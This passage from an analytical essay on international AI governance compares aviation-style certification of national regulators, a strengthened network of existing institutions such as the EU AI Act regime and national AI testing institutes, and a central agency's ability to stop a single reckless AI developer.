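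Certification also protects secrets better, which should make it easier for the United States and China to accept. But some safety standards depend on knowledge that leading developers want to hide. If a secret method cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability by 90 per cent, the organisation's threshold would be ten times too high, and the organisation might not know. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a stricter standard without explaining the technical reason, but its rivals would probably suspect a trick.

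Trade is the hardest part of the aviation model to adapt. An airport can identify a foreign plane, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineering firm used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could enforce trade restrictions on chip exports and on companies that sell access to a model, but a ban on every product made with AI's help would be nearly unworkable.

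Losing certification would also hurt small countries much more than large ones. A country that sells $5 billion of AI services a year, 80 per cent of it to certified states, could lose $4 billion. The United States has a large market of its own, and cutting it off would also hurt its customers. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key market left, others could follow. Their system also excludes AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services, which would tempt governments to reclassify their riskiest projects.

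Aviation's record is encouraging but doesn't prove that a similar agency would work for AI. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month. Accidents fell from 41 that year to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and pilot training account for some of the drop. Airlines also lose customers when planes crash, whereas an AI developer may gain customers by releasing a risky model first.

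For most frontier models, having states certify one another's regulators looks better than seabed-style licensing, because it is quicker and doesn't require every developer to reveal its methods to foreigners. But certification would be too weak for the few training runs that could cause a global catastrophe, since an audit might expose a careless regulator only after the damage was done. States could require joint approval for those runs and rely on certification for the rest.

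### Strengthening the institutions that already exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, want states to strengthen the existing regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them, rather than start with a new agency. They argue that governments see AI as a source of advantage over rivals and that many international institutions already struggle to make decisions. A new central agency would inherit both problems. A network of institutions would let states cooperate on one issue while deadlocked on another, and would bring in companies, cities and researchers as well as governments.

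Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments relied less on one central bargain and encouraged states, local authorities and companies to act on their own, with the UN climate panel supplying common evidence. Roberts and colleagues concede that actors in such a system can break their promises and that competition between states makes AI a harder case. In 2024 they called the network of institutions governing AI weak. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with it to put the policy tools into practice.

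Their claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is less convincing. It is true of running a small model, but training a frontier model requires thousands of chips from very few suppliers.

Parts of the network have since become much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU gained these powers without a global treaty, which supports Roberts and colleagues' argument. But the law exempts military uses and applies mainly to models that developers offer in Europe, so a developer that trained a dangerous system elsewhere and used it only internally could largely avoid it.

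National institutes that test AI models have also become useful. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues doubted that Britain's institute would become a recognised centre of expertise, because Britain had set it up alone. Its tests have since produced evidence about Claude Mythos 5 that was missing from the developer's disclosures. Similar institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States and the EU but not China. These institutes can warn governments about a model, but the British one began with no legal power to demand access to models or stop their release.

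The UN's scientific panel partly serves as the common expert body that Roberts and colleagues considered the highest priority. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings in the wider range of people they wanted, with companies, academics and civil society joining governments in Geneva (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Its first session ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" global system (Zhang, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

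Coordination has not kept up with the number of new bodies. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes two that appeared within three days in December 2025: Pax Silica, in which the United States and eight partners work on technology supply chains, and a foundation through which companies will develop shared standards for AI agents. China's WAICO followed in 2026. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls the field "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, has proposed a governance map and two other tools to help people navigate the field. Small foreign ministries that need such help to find the right meetings are unlikely to have much influence in them.

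Cihon and colleagues sensibly suggested in 2020 that researchers test such a network by monitoring whether its institutions contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being ordered to. By late 2026 the network had filled the gap in independent evidence fairly well and, at least in Europe, had partly filled the gap in control over sales. No international institution could forbid a dangerous training run.

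### Can a network stop one dangerous developer?

Critics of a network can reply that the climate precedent is misleading, because one reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. This makes a network hard to destroy, but one bad regulator could still let through a project that causes a catastrophe.

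Suppose ten countries each host one reckless project, and each country's regulator has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping it. The probability that they stop all ten is then 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A central agency that raised each chance to 99 per cent would stop all ten about 90 per cent of the time. Separate regulators do even worse if developers can move. If nine regulators are excellent and one misses half of all dangerous projects, a reckless developer would go to the country with the weak regulator.

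If ten countries all relied on a central agency's safety test and the test had a blind spot, they could all miss dangerous AI projects. Regulators using different tests might catch some of them. The agency should set a minimum standard and encourage countries to add their own tests.

How much a central agency would help depends mostly on the government where the developer works. A willing and capable government can stop the developer without any international body. If a willing government lacks experts, either a central agency or Trager and colleagues' certification body could send inspectors. If the government is protecting the developer, other countries have to apply pressure. A network of institutions handles this case worst, because each government can wait for another to act first or find an institution that still considers the evidence uncertain. A central agency could issue a single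 finding that triggered penalties everywhere, though this would work much better against a medium-sized country than against the United States or China.

A network could close part of this gap without becoming a full agency. Its members could let one body declare that a project had failed an agreed test, and promise in advance to stop selling the developer chips and cloud computing within days. That body would need very few other powers, so it would be less dangerous than an agency that also ran models and distributed benefits. But the developer could keep training on the chips it already had unless someone could switch them off remotely.
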